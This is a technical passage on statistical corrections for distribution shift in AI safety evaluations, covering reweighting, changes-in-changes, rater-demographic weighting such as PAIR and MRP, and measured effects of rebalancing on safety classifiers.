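The two-language example provides such a pair. If the true failure rate for language B in traffic is 15%, reweighting corrects an estimate that is 3.3 points too low. If the rate is 2%, because real speakers ask easier questions than the test does, the true overall rate is 3.2%. The raw estimate of 5.1% is then 1.9 points too high, and reweighting increases the error to 5.2 points. Both cases have the same test results and the same unlabelled traffic, for which only the language is recorded.

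Ben-David and colleagues examine three assumptions that might rule such pairs out: that the source and target inputs are similarly distributed, that some classifier of the kind being trained does well on both, and that covariate shift holds. They show that if either of the first two fails, the other assumptions can't guarantee success, so covariate shift is not enough by itself. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner later find that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled target data, which are usually cheap to collect.

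A popular alternative to weighting is to train an embedding in which source and target look the same. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a counterexample in which the embedding aligns the two sets and the classifier does well on the source but fails on the target, because the inputs within each class have shifted. The paper also proves a lower bound on the sum of the source and target errors when the class proportions differ. According to *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), this bound applies to any algorithm, and better alignment raises the bound.

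For example, suppose 50% of the test prompts are harmful, compared with 1% of the traffic, and an embedding makes the two sets look identical. A safety classifier that uses this embedding must flag the same share of both, so its error rates on the two sets add up to at least 49 percentage points. If it flags 50%, it is wrong on at least 49% of the traffic. Reweighting the test prompts so that 1% are harmful before aligning the two sets removes this minimum error, which is why MARS and OSTAR also estimate the class shares.

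### Learning a change in one subgroup and applying it to another

An evaluator may have judged plenty of real traffic in language A but none in language B, and may want to use the change from test to traffic in A to predict the change in B. Economists face a similar problem when a new policy affects one region but not its neighbour and they want to know what would have happened without it. Their standard method, difference-in-differences, assumes that without the policy the average would have changed by the same amount in both regions.

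Athey and Imbens (2006), in *Identification and Inference in Nonlinear Difference-in-Differences Models*, generalise this with a method called changes-in-changes, which uses the whole distribution of outcomes. Suppose a judge scores each response for severity from 0 to 100. Let F_AP(y) be the share of language A's test responses that score y or less, and F_AQ(y) the same share in traffic. The method changes a score of y in language B to

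k(y) = F_AQ⁻¹(F_AP(y)).

In words, it finds the percentile that y would have among A's test scores and replaces y with the score at that percentile in A's traffic. The working-paper version, Athey and Imbens (2002), sets out four assumptions. In terms of this example, each prompt has some unobserved level of difficulty, and:

- Prompts of equal difficulty receive equal scores in both languages, within the test and within traffic.
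- More difficult prompts receive higher scores.
- The mix of difficulties in each language is the same in traffic as in the test.
- Every level of difficulty found in language B also occurs in language A.

The third assumption doesn't suit a fixed model, because mainly the prompts change between the test and traffic. Athey and Imbens also describe a reversed version, which suits this case better. It allows the model to treat the languages differently but assumes that both languages have the same mix of difficulties as each other, in the test and in traffic. A benchmark that translates the same prompts into both languages roughly meets this condition in the test. Meeting it in traffic requires speakers of both languages to ask equally difficult questions, which is doubtful.

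To see how much the choice matters, suppose A's test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a test score of y becomes y²/100 in traffic, so the median falls from 50 to 25. B's test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 40, with an average of 20.

| Method | What it assumes | B's average score in traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | Both averages fall by the same number of points | 3.3 |
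| Changes-in-changes | Equal scores change equally | 5.3 |
| Reversed changes-in-changes | B's scores stay at 40% of A's at every percentile | 13.3 |

Difference-in-differences also gives impossible individual scores, since it would change a B score of 10 to −6.7. Athey and Imbens show that neither of the other two methods has any testable restriction when outcomes are continuous, so the evaluator can't use the data to choose between them and has to argue for one.

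Safety evaluations usually record only whether a response was harmful, and changes-in-changes can establish much less from such data. If A's failure rate rises from 4% in the test to 8% in traffic, the original assumptions imply only that B's rate is between its test value of 15% and 100%, because the data don't show how close B's harmless responses were to being harmful. Athey and Imbens can give a single figure only by adding a strong assumption, in effect that harmless responses are equally close to failing in both languages. One in 24 of A's harmless responses became harmful, and applying the same proportion to B's harmless responses gives a failure rate of 18.5%.

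*An Optimal Transport Approach to Causal Inference* (Torous, Gunsilius and Rigollet, 2021) extends changes-in-changes to several outcomes at once, such as severity and how much practical detail a response gives. The method computes the optimal transport map from the control group's earlier outcomes to its later ones, and applies it to the other group's earlier outcomes. Handling each outcome separately would ignore the correlations between them, and Torous and colleagues show that this can give badly wrong results. *A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data* (2025) also points out that separate handling ignores these correlations.

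With several outcomes, there is no single order from low to high, so the requirement that scores rise with difficulty needs a replacement. Torous and colleagues require the earlier and later outcomes to move in roughly the same direction. For any two units, with outcomes a and b before the change and a′ and b′ after it, this implies

(a − b) · (a′ − b′) ≥ 0.

The reversed example violates this condition because (0 − 10) × (11 − 1) = −100. The full condition applies the same idea to longer chains of units. The real data came from a study of fast-food restaurants after a minimum wage increase, with full-time and part-time employment as the two outcomes.

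A single map could also serve all subgroups when each prompt's subgroup is unknown. Zhou and Mareček (2023), in *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants*, construct such a map from each group's distribution in the wider population. They designed it to make the groups' distributions equal rather than to preserve outcomes, and they assume that the source is an unbiased sample of the population, which a red-team set usually isn't.

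### Borrowing from a majority group without copying its errors

Another option is to borrow a model of the outcome. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Adaptation Targeting Heterogeneous and Imbalanced Subgroups*, propose a method for a small subgroup that has a few labelled source examples and only unlabelled target ones. They assume that the outcome models for the small and the large subgroup differ in only a few coefficients. Their method, AIMS, has three stages:

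1. Estimate each subgroup's coefficients with a doubly robust correction for covariate shift.
2. Start from the large group's coefficients, and change one only if the small group's estimate differs from it by more than a threshold.
3. Check whether borrowing helped, and combine the borrowed model with one that uses only the small group's data.

Suppose three features of a prompt have coefficients of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 in language A, and noisy estimates of 2.2, 0.9 and 1.9 in language B. With a threshold of 0.5, AIMS treats the first two differences as noise and uses 2.0, 1.0 and 1.9 for B. In theory, if four of 100 relevant coefficients differ between the groups, borrowing shrinks the error that comes from the small group's data to roughly √(4/100), or a fifth, of what it would otherwise be.

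Borrowing can also do harm, which researchers call negative transfer. If most of the coefficients differ, the large group's model is a bad starting point. To guard against this, the third stage of AIMS splits the small group's data in half, builds both candidate models from one half, and compares them with a noisy but nearly unbiased estimate from the other. The candidate closer to this estimate gets more weight. AIMS then swaps the halves and averages the results. Zhou and colleagues prove that the final model's error shrinks about as fast as that of the better candidate, apart from a small added error from choosing between them.

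This protects against wrongly assuming that the two languages are alike, but not against a change between test and traffic within language B, because AIMS assumes that the same inputs have the same outcomes in test and traffic, and its safeguard uses no target labels. If nobody recorded slang, the 30% failure rate in traffic would go unnoticed. Zhou and colleagues also report applications only to the genetic risk of diabetes and the stability of proteins, which are far from red teaming.

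### Testing the assumptions with a few target labels

Evaluators have an advantage over many researchers in domain adaptation, because they can often create target labels by sending real prompts to the model and judging the responses. Suppose an evaluator does this with 50 random language B prompts from traffic and finds 15 failures, compared with 15 in 100 in the test. The difference between 30% and 15% has a standard error of

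√(0.30 × 0.70/50 + 0.15 × 0.85/100) = 7.4 points,

so the two rates differ by about two standard errors. That is reasonable evidence against group shift, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.5 to 29.5 points, so its size remains very uncertain.

The evaluator can then replace the test's failure rate for B with the rate from traffic. This raises the overall estimate from 8.4% to 14.4%, with a standard error of 2.6 points. The new estimate is less precise, but it no longer depends on the test prompts in B. Pooling all 150 B prompts would give 10.4%, but it would mix the two populations.

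A check this small can easily pass by luck when the assumption is false. If the true failure rate in traffic is 30%, a sample of 50 will show a difference of two standard errors only about half the time. Detecting the difference 80% of the time takes about 130 target prompts. Ten failures in 50 would not differ significantly from the test result, but the failure rate in traffic could still be 18 points higher than in the test. The evaluator should therefore report the interval for the difference instead of saying that the assumption passed. Checking 20 subgroups at this threshold would also produce about one false alarm on average.

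The most useful place to look depends on the assumption being checked. A few labels are enough to detect a reversed transport map. If the matching were right for 90% of the prompts at position 1, the chance that five random ones would all be harmful is one in 100,000.

Label shift is harder to check when harmful prompts are rare. If 1% of messages are harmful, a random sample of 500 contains about five harmful ones, too few to measure recall. The evaluator can instead label 100 messages that the classifier has flagged. With 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, the classifier should have 15.4% precision on this traffic, so about 15 of the 100 should be harmful. If 40 are harmful, the assumed harmful share or at least one of the error rates is wrong, but the evaluator can't tell which from this check alone.

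Small samples also miss changes in a subgroup where failures are rare. If language A's failure rate in traffic were 8% instead of 4%, the overall rate would be 2.4 points higher than estimated, but with a sample of 50, the 4-point difference would be only about one standard error. The check needs much larger samples at the lower failure rates common in ordinary traffic. Detecting a rise from one failure in 1,000 responses to two, with an 80% chance of success, takes about 23,500 judged responses from the test and as many from traffic.

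## When the raters are the unrepresentative sample

So far, each response has had one correct label, but labels depend on who gives them. Let h_g(x) be the share of rater group g that would call the model's response to prompt x harmful, and let π_g be that group's share of the people whose judgement the result should reflect. The failure rate is then

R = Σ_x Q(x) Σ_g π_g h_g(x),

an average over raters as well as prompts. The wrong mix of raters biases it even when the prompts match the traffic perfectly.

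Suppose group A calls 30% of a set of responses harmful and group B calls 60% harmful. A rater pool that is 80% A gives a failure rate of 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60% = 36%. If the population is evenly split, the rate should be 45%. As with prompts, reweighting corrects this, with each A vote weighted by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each B vote by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weights reduce the effective sample size from 100 raters to 64. This size is measured in raters rather than labels because having the same 20 members of B label more responses tells us little about the rest of B.

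### Weighting votes and weighting rates

Researchers often reduce the votes on each response to a single majority label. Suppose all raters call 30% of the responses harmful, only group B calls another 30% harmful, and nobody calls the remaining 40% harmful. If B makes up 49% of the population, the weighted votes average 44.7% harmful, but only 30% of the responses are labeled harmful by weighted majority. Raising B's share to 51% moves the average only to 45.3%, but it doubles the failure rate under majority labels to 60%.

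The result also depends on how people disagree within each group. Suppose 30% of A and 60% of B object to every response. The weighted vote against each response is then 45%, so a majority vote passes them all and the failure rate is 0%. Taking a majority within each group first gives failure rates of 0% for A and 100% for B, which average 50%. The average of the weighted votes is still 45%.

An evaluator can use majority labels to estimate how many responses most people would object to, if the votes are weighted before they are counted. To estimate the average judgement, the evaluator should skip the majority step. Either way, the dataset has to include the individual votes, because they can't be recovered from the majority labels.

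### How far rater groups differ

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports safety ratings from 123 people in the United States, who all rated the same 350 chatbot conversations in which testers had tried to provoke unsafe replies. Removing 19 raters for poor work left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with the usual three to five. The remaining raters included 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial people. About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure", so counting "unsure" as unsafe instead of safe would raise the failure rate by about six points.

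Safety experts labelled the same conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. The experts labelled 30% of all the conversations unsafe when the crowd had labelled them safe, and 4% safe when the crowd had labelled them unsafe. Using the experts' labels therefore raises the failure rate by about 26 percentage points.

Differences between demographic groups are harder to establish. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed 101,286 ratings by 252 people in the United States and India, including ratings of those 350 conversations. In one conversation, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agrees to wait. Among White raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of Black raters. But the researchers chose this case as an illustration, and across the whole dataset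 race had no clear effect alone, only in combination with gender. East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were less likely than White raters of either gender to call one safe.

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) presents POPQUORN, a dataset that includes 13,036 ratings of how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments are, on a scale from 1 to 5. The 262 raters came from a sample matched to the American population by sex, age and race. Black raters scored the same comments 0.29 points higher than White raters did, and people aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points higher than those aged 18 to 25. Men's and women's scores did not differ significantly.

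These figures are less certain than they look. Pei and Jurgens's regression had a separate baseline for each comment but not for each rater, so it treated the roughly 50 ratings from one person as independent. If a fifth of the remaining variation came from some people being stricter than others, the true standard errors for group differences would be √(1 + 49 × 0.2) = 3.3 times as large as reported. The 0.18-point gap between Black and Asian raters would then be 1.2 standard errors from zero, not the reported 4.1.

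*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed POPQUORN with a separate baseline for each rater and found no clear effect of any demographic characteristic by itself. Two effects remained that depended on the text: older raters reacted more strongly to hateful words, and gender made a difference for comments that named people. The method shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so it may have hidden some real differences. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) also gave each rater a baseline. An effect of gender on sexism labels was no longer significant after a statistical correction, but raters' social and political attitudes did predict their labels.

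In Homan and colleagues' results, baselines for each rater and each conversation explained 58.8% of the variation in ratings, and adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this only to 60.4%. However, the rater baselines already include any difference between groups, so this comparison can't show that the groups have the same average. Group membership can also explain little of the variation and still matter for a failure rate. In the 80/20 example, it explains only 6% of the variance in individual votes, yet correcting the mix changes the failure rate by nine points.

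*Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) found more evidence that rater demographics matter. It studied polarisation, in which the ratings of a comment form two separate peaks, and compared real rater groups with random groups of the same size. Gender and race consistently helped to explain polarisation in four datasets, including the racism labels in DICES. This is compatible with the weak average effects, because women might rate one comment as more toxic than men do and another as less toxic. Such differences cancel out in an overall failure rate but still appear in the rate for a single harm type. An evaluator should therefore compare rater groups within each harm type before deciding that the mix of raters doesn't matter.

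Replacing the raters with a language model doesn't avoid the problem. Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs*, compared two models' labels with 219,359 human ratings from five datasets. The only consistent racial difference was that the models' labels correlated more closely with White raters' averages than with Black raters'. For GPT-4o mini on POPQUORN, the correlation was 0.67 for White raters and 0.42 for Black raters. Part of that gap is probably an artefact, because the White average for a comment combines about seven ratings and the Black average about one, which makes the Black average noisier and lowers its correlation with the models' labels. The gap in exact agreement with individual ratings was only about three percentage points after adjustment for factors such as the comment's difficulty.

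### PAIR

Population-Aligned Instance Replication, or PAIR, corrects the mix of raters in training data by duplicating labels. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, describe these steps:

1. Give each group of raters its post-stratification weight.
2. Multiply all the weights by one constant, chosen to bring them close to whole numbers.
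3. Round each weight, and include each of the group's labels that many times.

In the 80/20 example, multiplying the weights of 0.625 and 2.5 by 1.6 gives 1 and 4, so each A label appears once and each B label four times. The 80 A raters and 20 B raters then provide 80 votes per group.

The researchers tested PAIR in a simulation based on 3,000 real tweets. They drew 12 real raters' labels for each tweet and calculated the share p who found it offensive. They then simulated a population split equally between two types of people. Type A finds the tweet offensive with probability p − β and type B with probability p + β, with both probabilities restricted to between 0 and 1. They tried values of β from 5 to 30 percentage points and built four training sets for each value. The last column shows the expected error in a tweet's share of "offensive" labels when β is 30 points and neither probability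 has to be adjusted to stay within those limits.

| Training set | A labels per tweet | B labels per tweet | Expected error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Unbalanced, nine labels | 6 | 3 | −10 |
| Unbalanced, 12 labels | 9 | 3 | −15 |
| PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice | 0 |

They trained a classifier on 2,000 of the tweets and tested it on 500. They measured calibration as the average gap between the classifier's probability and p. On offensive language, PAIR did about as well as the representative set, and its error didn't increase with β. The errors from both unbalanced sets were larger and grew with β. Accuracy, measured by the F1 score, was about the same for all four sets, since a shift of ten points changes a yes-or-no decision only for tweets near the threshold.

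On hate speech, which made up 16.7% of the labels, PAIR improved neither calibration nor accuracy on the full test set. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of these labels and the design of the simulation. The limit at zero probably also contributes. If no real rater called a tweet hateful and β is 20 points, type A stays at 0% and type B rises to 20%. The representative pool then calls the tweet hateful 10% of the time and the nine-label unbalanced pool 6.7%, which is closer to the 0% used as the correct answer. On ambiguous tweets, where p was between 40% and 60%, PAIR seemed to help with hate speech as well.

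The simulation shows that duplication works when the evaluator knows which types of rater matter, but it can't show that age or race identifies those types in real data. It also tested only training. In an evaluation, the evaluator can apply the weights directly, without rounding. Duplicates can also mislead in an evaluation, because software that treats the 160 votes in the 80/20 example as independent will report a standard error that is far too small.

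### Multilevel regression and post-stratification

Weighting and duplication both rely entirely on the raters in each group, however few there are. Dividing the 104 DICES raters by five racial groups, two genders and three age groups gives 30 cells with an average of 3.5 people each. Multilevel regression and post-stratification, a method from survey research, fits a regression that estimates how each cell would judge the responses, drawing partly on raters in other cells. It then averages these estimates, weighting each by its cell's share of the population, as in the post-stratification of prompts.

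The regression pulls the estimates for small cells towards the rate that it predicts from the raters' characteristics:

estimate = s × observed rate + (1 − s) × predicted rate, where s = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

Here n is the number of raters in the cell, σ is the standard deviation between raters within a cell, and τ is the standard deviation of cells' true rates around the predicted rates. Suppose four raters in a cell call 80% of responses harmful, the predicted rate is 40%, σ is 20 points and τ is 10. Then s is 0.5 and the estimate is 60%. With 40 raters, the estimate would be 76%. PAIR's estimate would be 80% in both cases.

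The regression can also give an estimate for a cell with no raters, whereas PAIR has no ratings to copy. But it makes a small group with unusual views look more ordinary than it is, which matters if the evaluator recruited the group to find out where it disagrees with the majority. Homan and colleagues used their models to study disagreement, not to estimate a population's failure rate, but the models could serve as the first stage.

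### Do recruited raters judge as their group would?

All these methods assume that the recruited members of a group judge responses as its other members would. If the B raters in the example call 60% of responses harmful but B as a whole would call 45% harmful, the true population rate is 37.5%. The weighted estimate is still 45%, which is 7.5 points too high, while the uncorrected 36% is 1.5 points too low, so weighting makes the error five times as large.

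Maurer and colleagues ran the closest test, using D3CODE, an international dataset of toxicity ratings. They randomly divided its 4,309 raters into two halves with similar characteristics and analysed each half's ratings of the same comments. About half of the effects appeared in both halves. A link between living in Egypt and responding differently to abusive words appeared in only one.

That is weaker evidence of disagreement within groups than it seems. If an effect is real and each half has a 70% chance of detecting it, both halves will detect it 49% of the time and at least one will 91% of the time. Only 54% of the effects found in either half would then appear in both, even if raters in the two halves held the same views. The test also can't show how people who sign up for rating work differ from people who don't, because both halves were recruited the same way. An evaluator could look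 for such differences by recruiting members of one group another way, such as through a telephone survey, and asking them to rate the same responses.

Quality checks can also make a pool of raters less representative. In DICES, they removed 14 of the 61 men but only five of the 62 women, and six of the 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latine raters. Homan and colleagues treated unusually frequent disagreement with the others as one reason to suspect a rater. They inspected each case by hand before removing anyone, but a rule like this could remove people with sincere minority views. Checks that don't depend on a rater's opinions, such as how long the rater took, are safer.

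### Whose judgement should count

Even with perfect data on every group, the evaluator must still choose π_g. One option is to use each group's share of the population. The failure rate then reflects how the public would judge the model, and the evaluator doesn't have to decide whose opinion deserves extra weight. But small groups have little influence over how content that targets them is rated. If Black people cast 15% of the votes on the lynching conversation and White people cast the rest, the DICES percentages imply that 41% of the votes would be "unsafe", so the conversation would pass under majority vote.

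The alternative is to give more weight to the people most affected by a response, who bear the harm and may recognise insults or coded language that others miss. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compared specialised rater pools with a control pool. Aroyo and colleagues cite it as evidence that African American and LGBTQ raters judge toxicity differently from people outside these groups. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) uses DICES to identify views that a majority vote would suppress.

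This approach makes the weights depend on the response, so π_g becomes π_g(x), and someone has to decide whom each response affects. That is fairly clear for a slur but not for false medical advice or instructions for a weapon, which could harm anyone. Members of an affected group also disagree with each other. Nearly a third of the Black raters did not call the lynching conversation unsafe, so consulting the group still requires a rule for combining its members' votes.

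Much of the dispute depends on what the raters judge. *ModelCitizens* (2025) collected six ratings of each post, balanced between members of the targeted group and outsiders, and asked all of them whether the post would be toxic to that group. This is partly a question of fact that members of the group are better placed to answer, so weighting by population would mostly add outsiders' mistakes. Whether a chatbot should be allowed to give a response is a question of values, on which outsiders also have a legitimate say, especially if a stricter rule would block answers they want. An evaluator can ask the two questions separately and publish the rates for each rater group, so that readers who disagree about π_g can apply their own weights.

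## Measured effects of rebalancing on safety classifiers

Weighting an evaluation changes the reported figure and leaves the model as it was. Weighting the training data changes the model. If ℓ_i is a classifier's error on training example i, training with weights means looking for the classifier that minimises

Σ w_i ℓ_i,

so a heavier example has more influence on what the classifier learns. The experiments below concern training. They bear on weighted evaluations only through what they show about shift, meaning how safety data differ from one source to another.

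### Testing on a dataset the classifier has never seen

Fomin pooled about 105,000 malicious and benign prompts from 18 datasets, two of which he merged for most tests. He trained a logistic regression on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads a prompt, and tested it in two ways. For cross-validation, he split the pool at random into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four, so every dataset appeared in both training and testing. For the harder test, he trained on all the datasets except one and tested on the one left out.

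He measured performance by AUC, the chance that the classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random benign one. It was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on held-out datasets, so the share of pairs ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. With three other language models, AUC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 points. The table shows accuracy for the six datasets that come with an official test set. (The two columns use different samples of each dataset.)

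| Dataset | Other prompts from it in training | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron (company emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Weighting the test results could not have revealed this drop. Any weighted average of the middle column lies between 80.2% and 99.5%, but the classifier's accuracy on Jayavibhav was 69.1% when the dataset was new to it. Testing a safety classifier on the datasets that supplied its training prompts provides no evidence about its accuracy on new sources, however the results are weighted.

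Fomin then tried to close the gap by weighting the training data.

| Weighting | Change in held-out performance (points) |
|---|---|
| Each dataset counts equally (weight 1/n for a dataset of n prompts) | −1.0 |
| A milder version (weight 1/√n) | −0.5 |
| Each attack category counts equally | −0.8 |
| Classes balanced for each dataset | 0.0 |
| Classes balanced over the whole pool | −0.1 |

Fomin doesn't name the metric for these changes. It is probably accuracy, which averaged 81.8% beforehand, so these changes aren't directly comparable with the 8.4-point drop in AUC. The zero change from class balancing is unsurprising because the original classifier already balanced the classes.

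Because the datasets differ so much in size, weighting them equally makes a prompt from HarmBench (400 prompts) count 37.5 times as much as one from BIPIA (15,000 prompts). Over the whole pool, these weights reduce the effective sample size from 105,000 to about 27,000, and they add no prompts from the missing source.

### Why the weights had so little effect

Class weights in training change a flexible classifier's probabilities in the same way as Saerens and colleagues' correction does afterwards. If 30% of the training prompts with certain features are malicious and each malicious prompt counts four times, the classifier learns to assign such prompts a 63% probability of being malicious instead of 30%. If none or all of them are malicious, weighting doesn't change the probability. Every Enron email in Fomin's pool is benign, so features found only in those emails predict "benign" no matter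 how much the emails count. Weights that depend only on the dataset count its malicious and benign prompts equally, so they can change predictions only for prompts that resemble several datasets. Such prompts seem to be uncommon, since a separate classifier could identify the source dataset 89.1% of the time from the same activations.

This explanation is an inference from the design, and Fomin didn't test it. It is also incomplete, because a logistic regression can't treat every dataset separately, and the weights still influence which datasets it fits best. Datasets with a single class aren't the whole problem either, since the average gap was still 12.5 points when Fomin looked only at five datasets with a more even mix of malicious and benign prompts.

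Fomin also tried deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best predicted which dataset an example came from before training. Held-out performance fell by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02. The effects on individual datasets ranged from a gain of 21.4 points on one set of email attacks to a loss of 34.4 on a set of attacks hidden in tool outputs. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to help identify attacks too, although Fomin doesn't consider this proof.

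When a large neural network fits every training example almost perfectly, each loss ℓ_i is close to zero, so the weighted sum is close to zero for any weights. The weights can still affect the result by changing the course of training, or when settings stop the network from fitting the data so closely. They sometimes matter a great deal, as with Jo and colleagues' transport weights for bird photographs, but the training data in that case included every subgroup in the test.

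### Balancing dialects in an image generator's filter

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) reports a case where balancing worked for filters that check users' prompts for harmful content before an image generator runs. The study used GPT-5.4 to translate each of 4,616 Standard American English prompts into five other varieties of English: African American, Chicano, Colloquial Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican.

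Translating prompts into other dialects of English changed how often existing filters flagged them, sometimes raising the rate and sometimes lowering it. NSFW-T, an open-source filter, flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in Standard American English, 43.8% of their Chicano English versions and 8.0% of their Jamaican English versions. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 30.0% of the harmful prompts in Standard American English but only 25.4% in Jamaican English. Random typos moved a prompt's embedding as far as translation did but changed NSFW-T's false-positive rate by less than half a percentage point, so unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain the difference. No native speakers checked the translations, which may exaggerate or miss features of real speech.

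To find the cause, Kim and colleagues trained their own filters on different mixes of dialects. They used DistilBERT, the small language model behind NSFW-T, kept the total number of training prompts constant, and repeated each experiment ten times. In the table, the gap is the average difference between a dialect's false-positive rate and that of Standard American English. The numbers of dialect prompts are approximate, calculated from the size of the training set.

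| Standard American English in training | Dialect prompts | Gap (points) | Accuracy in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 11.47 | 68.17% |
| 99.5% | 21 | 5.24 | 84.58% |
| 99.5%, with balanced sampling | 21 | 3.00 | 90.79% |
| 99% | 42 | 0.12 | 99.54% |
| One sixth (all varieties equal) | 3,460 | 0.00 | 99.95% |

Equal shares in the training data removed the gap, but about eight prompts per dialect removed nearly all of it. The gap appeared only when the training data contained almost no dialect prompts.

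Of the methods in the table, balanced sampling is the closest to weighting. It uses the same 21 dialect prompts but draws equally often from each combination of dialect and label, so the filter trains on the rare combinations many more times. Kim and colleagues conclude that this reduces the gap, but the results varied so much between runs that the 2.2-point improvement has a standard error of about 2.8, if the runs were independent. A more complex method, which also concentrates on the group with the largest error, reached 2.93 points, but ten runs can't distinguish it from the other two either. The evidence for adding dialect prompts is much stronger, since the difference between none and equal shares is about five standard errors.

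### What differs between the two cases

Fomin's experiments and the dialect experiments differ in several ways. Neither study varied these differences one at a time, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

The dialect filters probably closed the gap because they were trained on examples from the target. In every case where the gap closed, the training data included prompts in the dialects used for testing. Fomin deliberately excluded the target dataset from training. Kim and colleagues couldn't apply balanced sampling because their training data had no dialect prompts to sample more often.

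Whether subgroup predicts label probably matters too. Each dialect contained translations of the same prompts with the same labels, so dialect did not predict whether a prompt was harmful, and a filter trained on all of them could learn to ignore it. In Fomin's pool, the source was often enough to predict the label.

The dialect test may also have been too easy. In both training and testing, the harmful prompts came from one benchmark and the harmless ones from captions of ordinary photographs. A filter could reach nearly 100% accuracy by telling the two sources apart, the shortcut Fomin warns about. On harmful prompts from another benchmark, the balanced filter might do worse in every dialect, even if it still treated the dialects equally. The two studies also trained different kinds of classifier, and nobody has checked how much that affected the results.

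Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) propose a more general account in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*. They fine-tuned models on images and on online comments, varying one subgroup's share of the training data from 0% to 100% with the total size fixed. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether they made up none or all of its training data. A skin-lesion classifier was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its training data included none of them.

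They found that neither a subgroup's rarity in the original training data nor the model's initial accuracy on it reliably predicted whether more examples would help. They hypothesized that a subgroup's share matters when the model represents its examples very differently from the rest. They proved part of this for models in which only the last layer changes during fine-tuning. If the subgroups' representations are almost the same within each class, changing the subgroups' shares can't greatly change the difference in accuracy between them. An evaluator can measure how much the representations differ before paying for new data. The hypothesis fits Fomin's results, since datasets that are easy to tell apart would each need examples of their own, but he didn't test it.

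*Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble* (2024) combined weighting with new matched examples to train a small classifier that takes the scores of three existing safety classifiers as input. The researchers first measured which identity groups received unfair scores, then added versions of each training text that mentioned other groups and sampled more often from the groups with the worst scores. For hate, the variance in scores between versions of the same text fell by 66%. A measure of precision across thresholds fell by 1.8% on the original test and rose by about 14% on a test with matched versions. The study made both changes together, so its results don't separate the effect of the weights from that of the new examples. Later dialect experiments did separate new examples from heavier use of old ones, and found clear evidence only for new examples.

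### Training at the natural harmful rate

In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested how class balance affects a safety classifier for Taiwan. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier on prompts from a Taiwanese chatbot and a popular online forum. Of these prompts, 7.2% were unsafe, which they consider close to the natural rate. They compared this version with one trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, using a test set of 133 unsafe and 532 safe prompts.

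| Model | Training prompts | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, not fine-tuned | 0 | 84.3% | 56.4% | 2.6% |
| Natural rate | 16,267 | 99.2% | 94.0% | 0.2% |
| Balanced | 2,336 | 96.2% | 96.2% | 0.9% |

The natural-rate model had higher precision and slightly lower recall than the balanced model. It missed three more unsafe prompts and raised one false alarm instead of five. If those error rates held in traffic with 7.2% unsafe prompts, precision would be about 97% for the natural-rate model and 89% for the balanced one, but a few more or fewer false alarms would change both figures considerably. Both far outperformed the original model, so local data mattered more than the class mix.

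Chu and colleagues balanced the classes by discarding safe prompts. Both training sets contain about 1,170 unsafe prompts, but the balanced one has about 14,000 fewer safe ones. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of balance with the effect of having less data. Chu and colleagues could have kept all the prompts by using class weights, but they didn't test this.

Changing the threshold would produce part of this result. If both models are calibrated to their own training mix, a prompt to which the natural-rate model assigns a 7.2% probability of being unsafe gets 50% from the balanced model. At the same 50% threshold, the balanced model therefore flags more safe and unsafe prompts, which raises both recall and false alarms. The natural-rate model also ranked prompts slightly better across all thresholds, which a threshold change can't explain. The extra safe prompts in its training data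 may be the reason.

### Synthetic examples of the rare class

Developers can create synthetic examples of a rare class instead of discarding examples of a common one. SMOTE, the best-known method for numerical data, creates a new point between two real examples of the rare class. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh, 2026) tested 91 such methods on medical, financial and other tabular data.

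Developers usually check a synthetic point by seeing whether its nearest real neighbour belongs to the rare class. That neighbour is often one of the two examples used to produce the point, so the check is biased towards passing. Hassanat and colleagues instead generated points from half of the data and looked for neighbours in the other half. The usual check passed 30, 14 and 19 of the methods for generating points on three clinical datasets, while the new check passed none.

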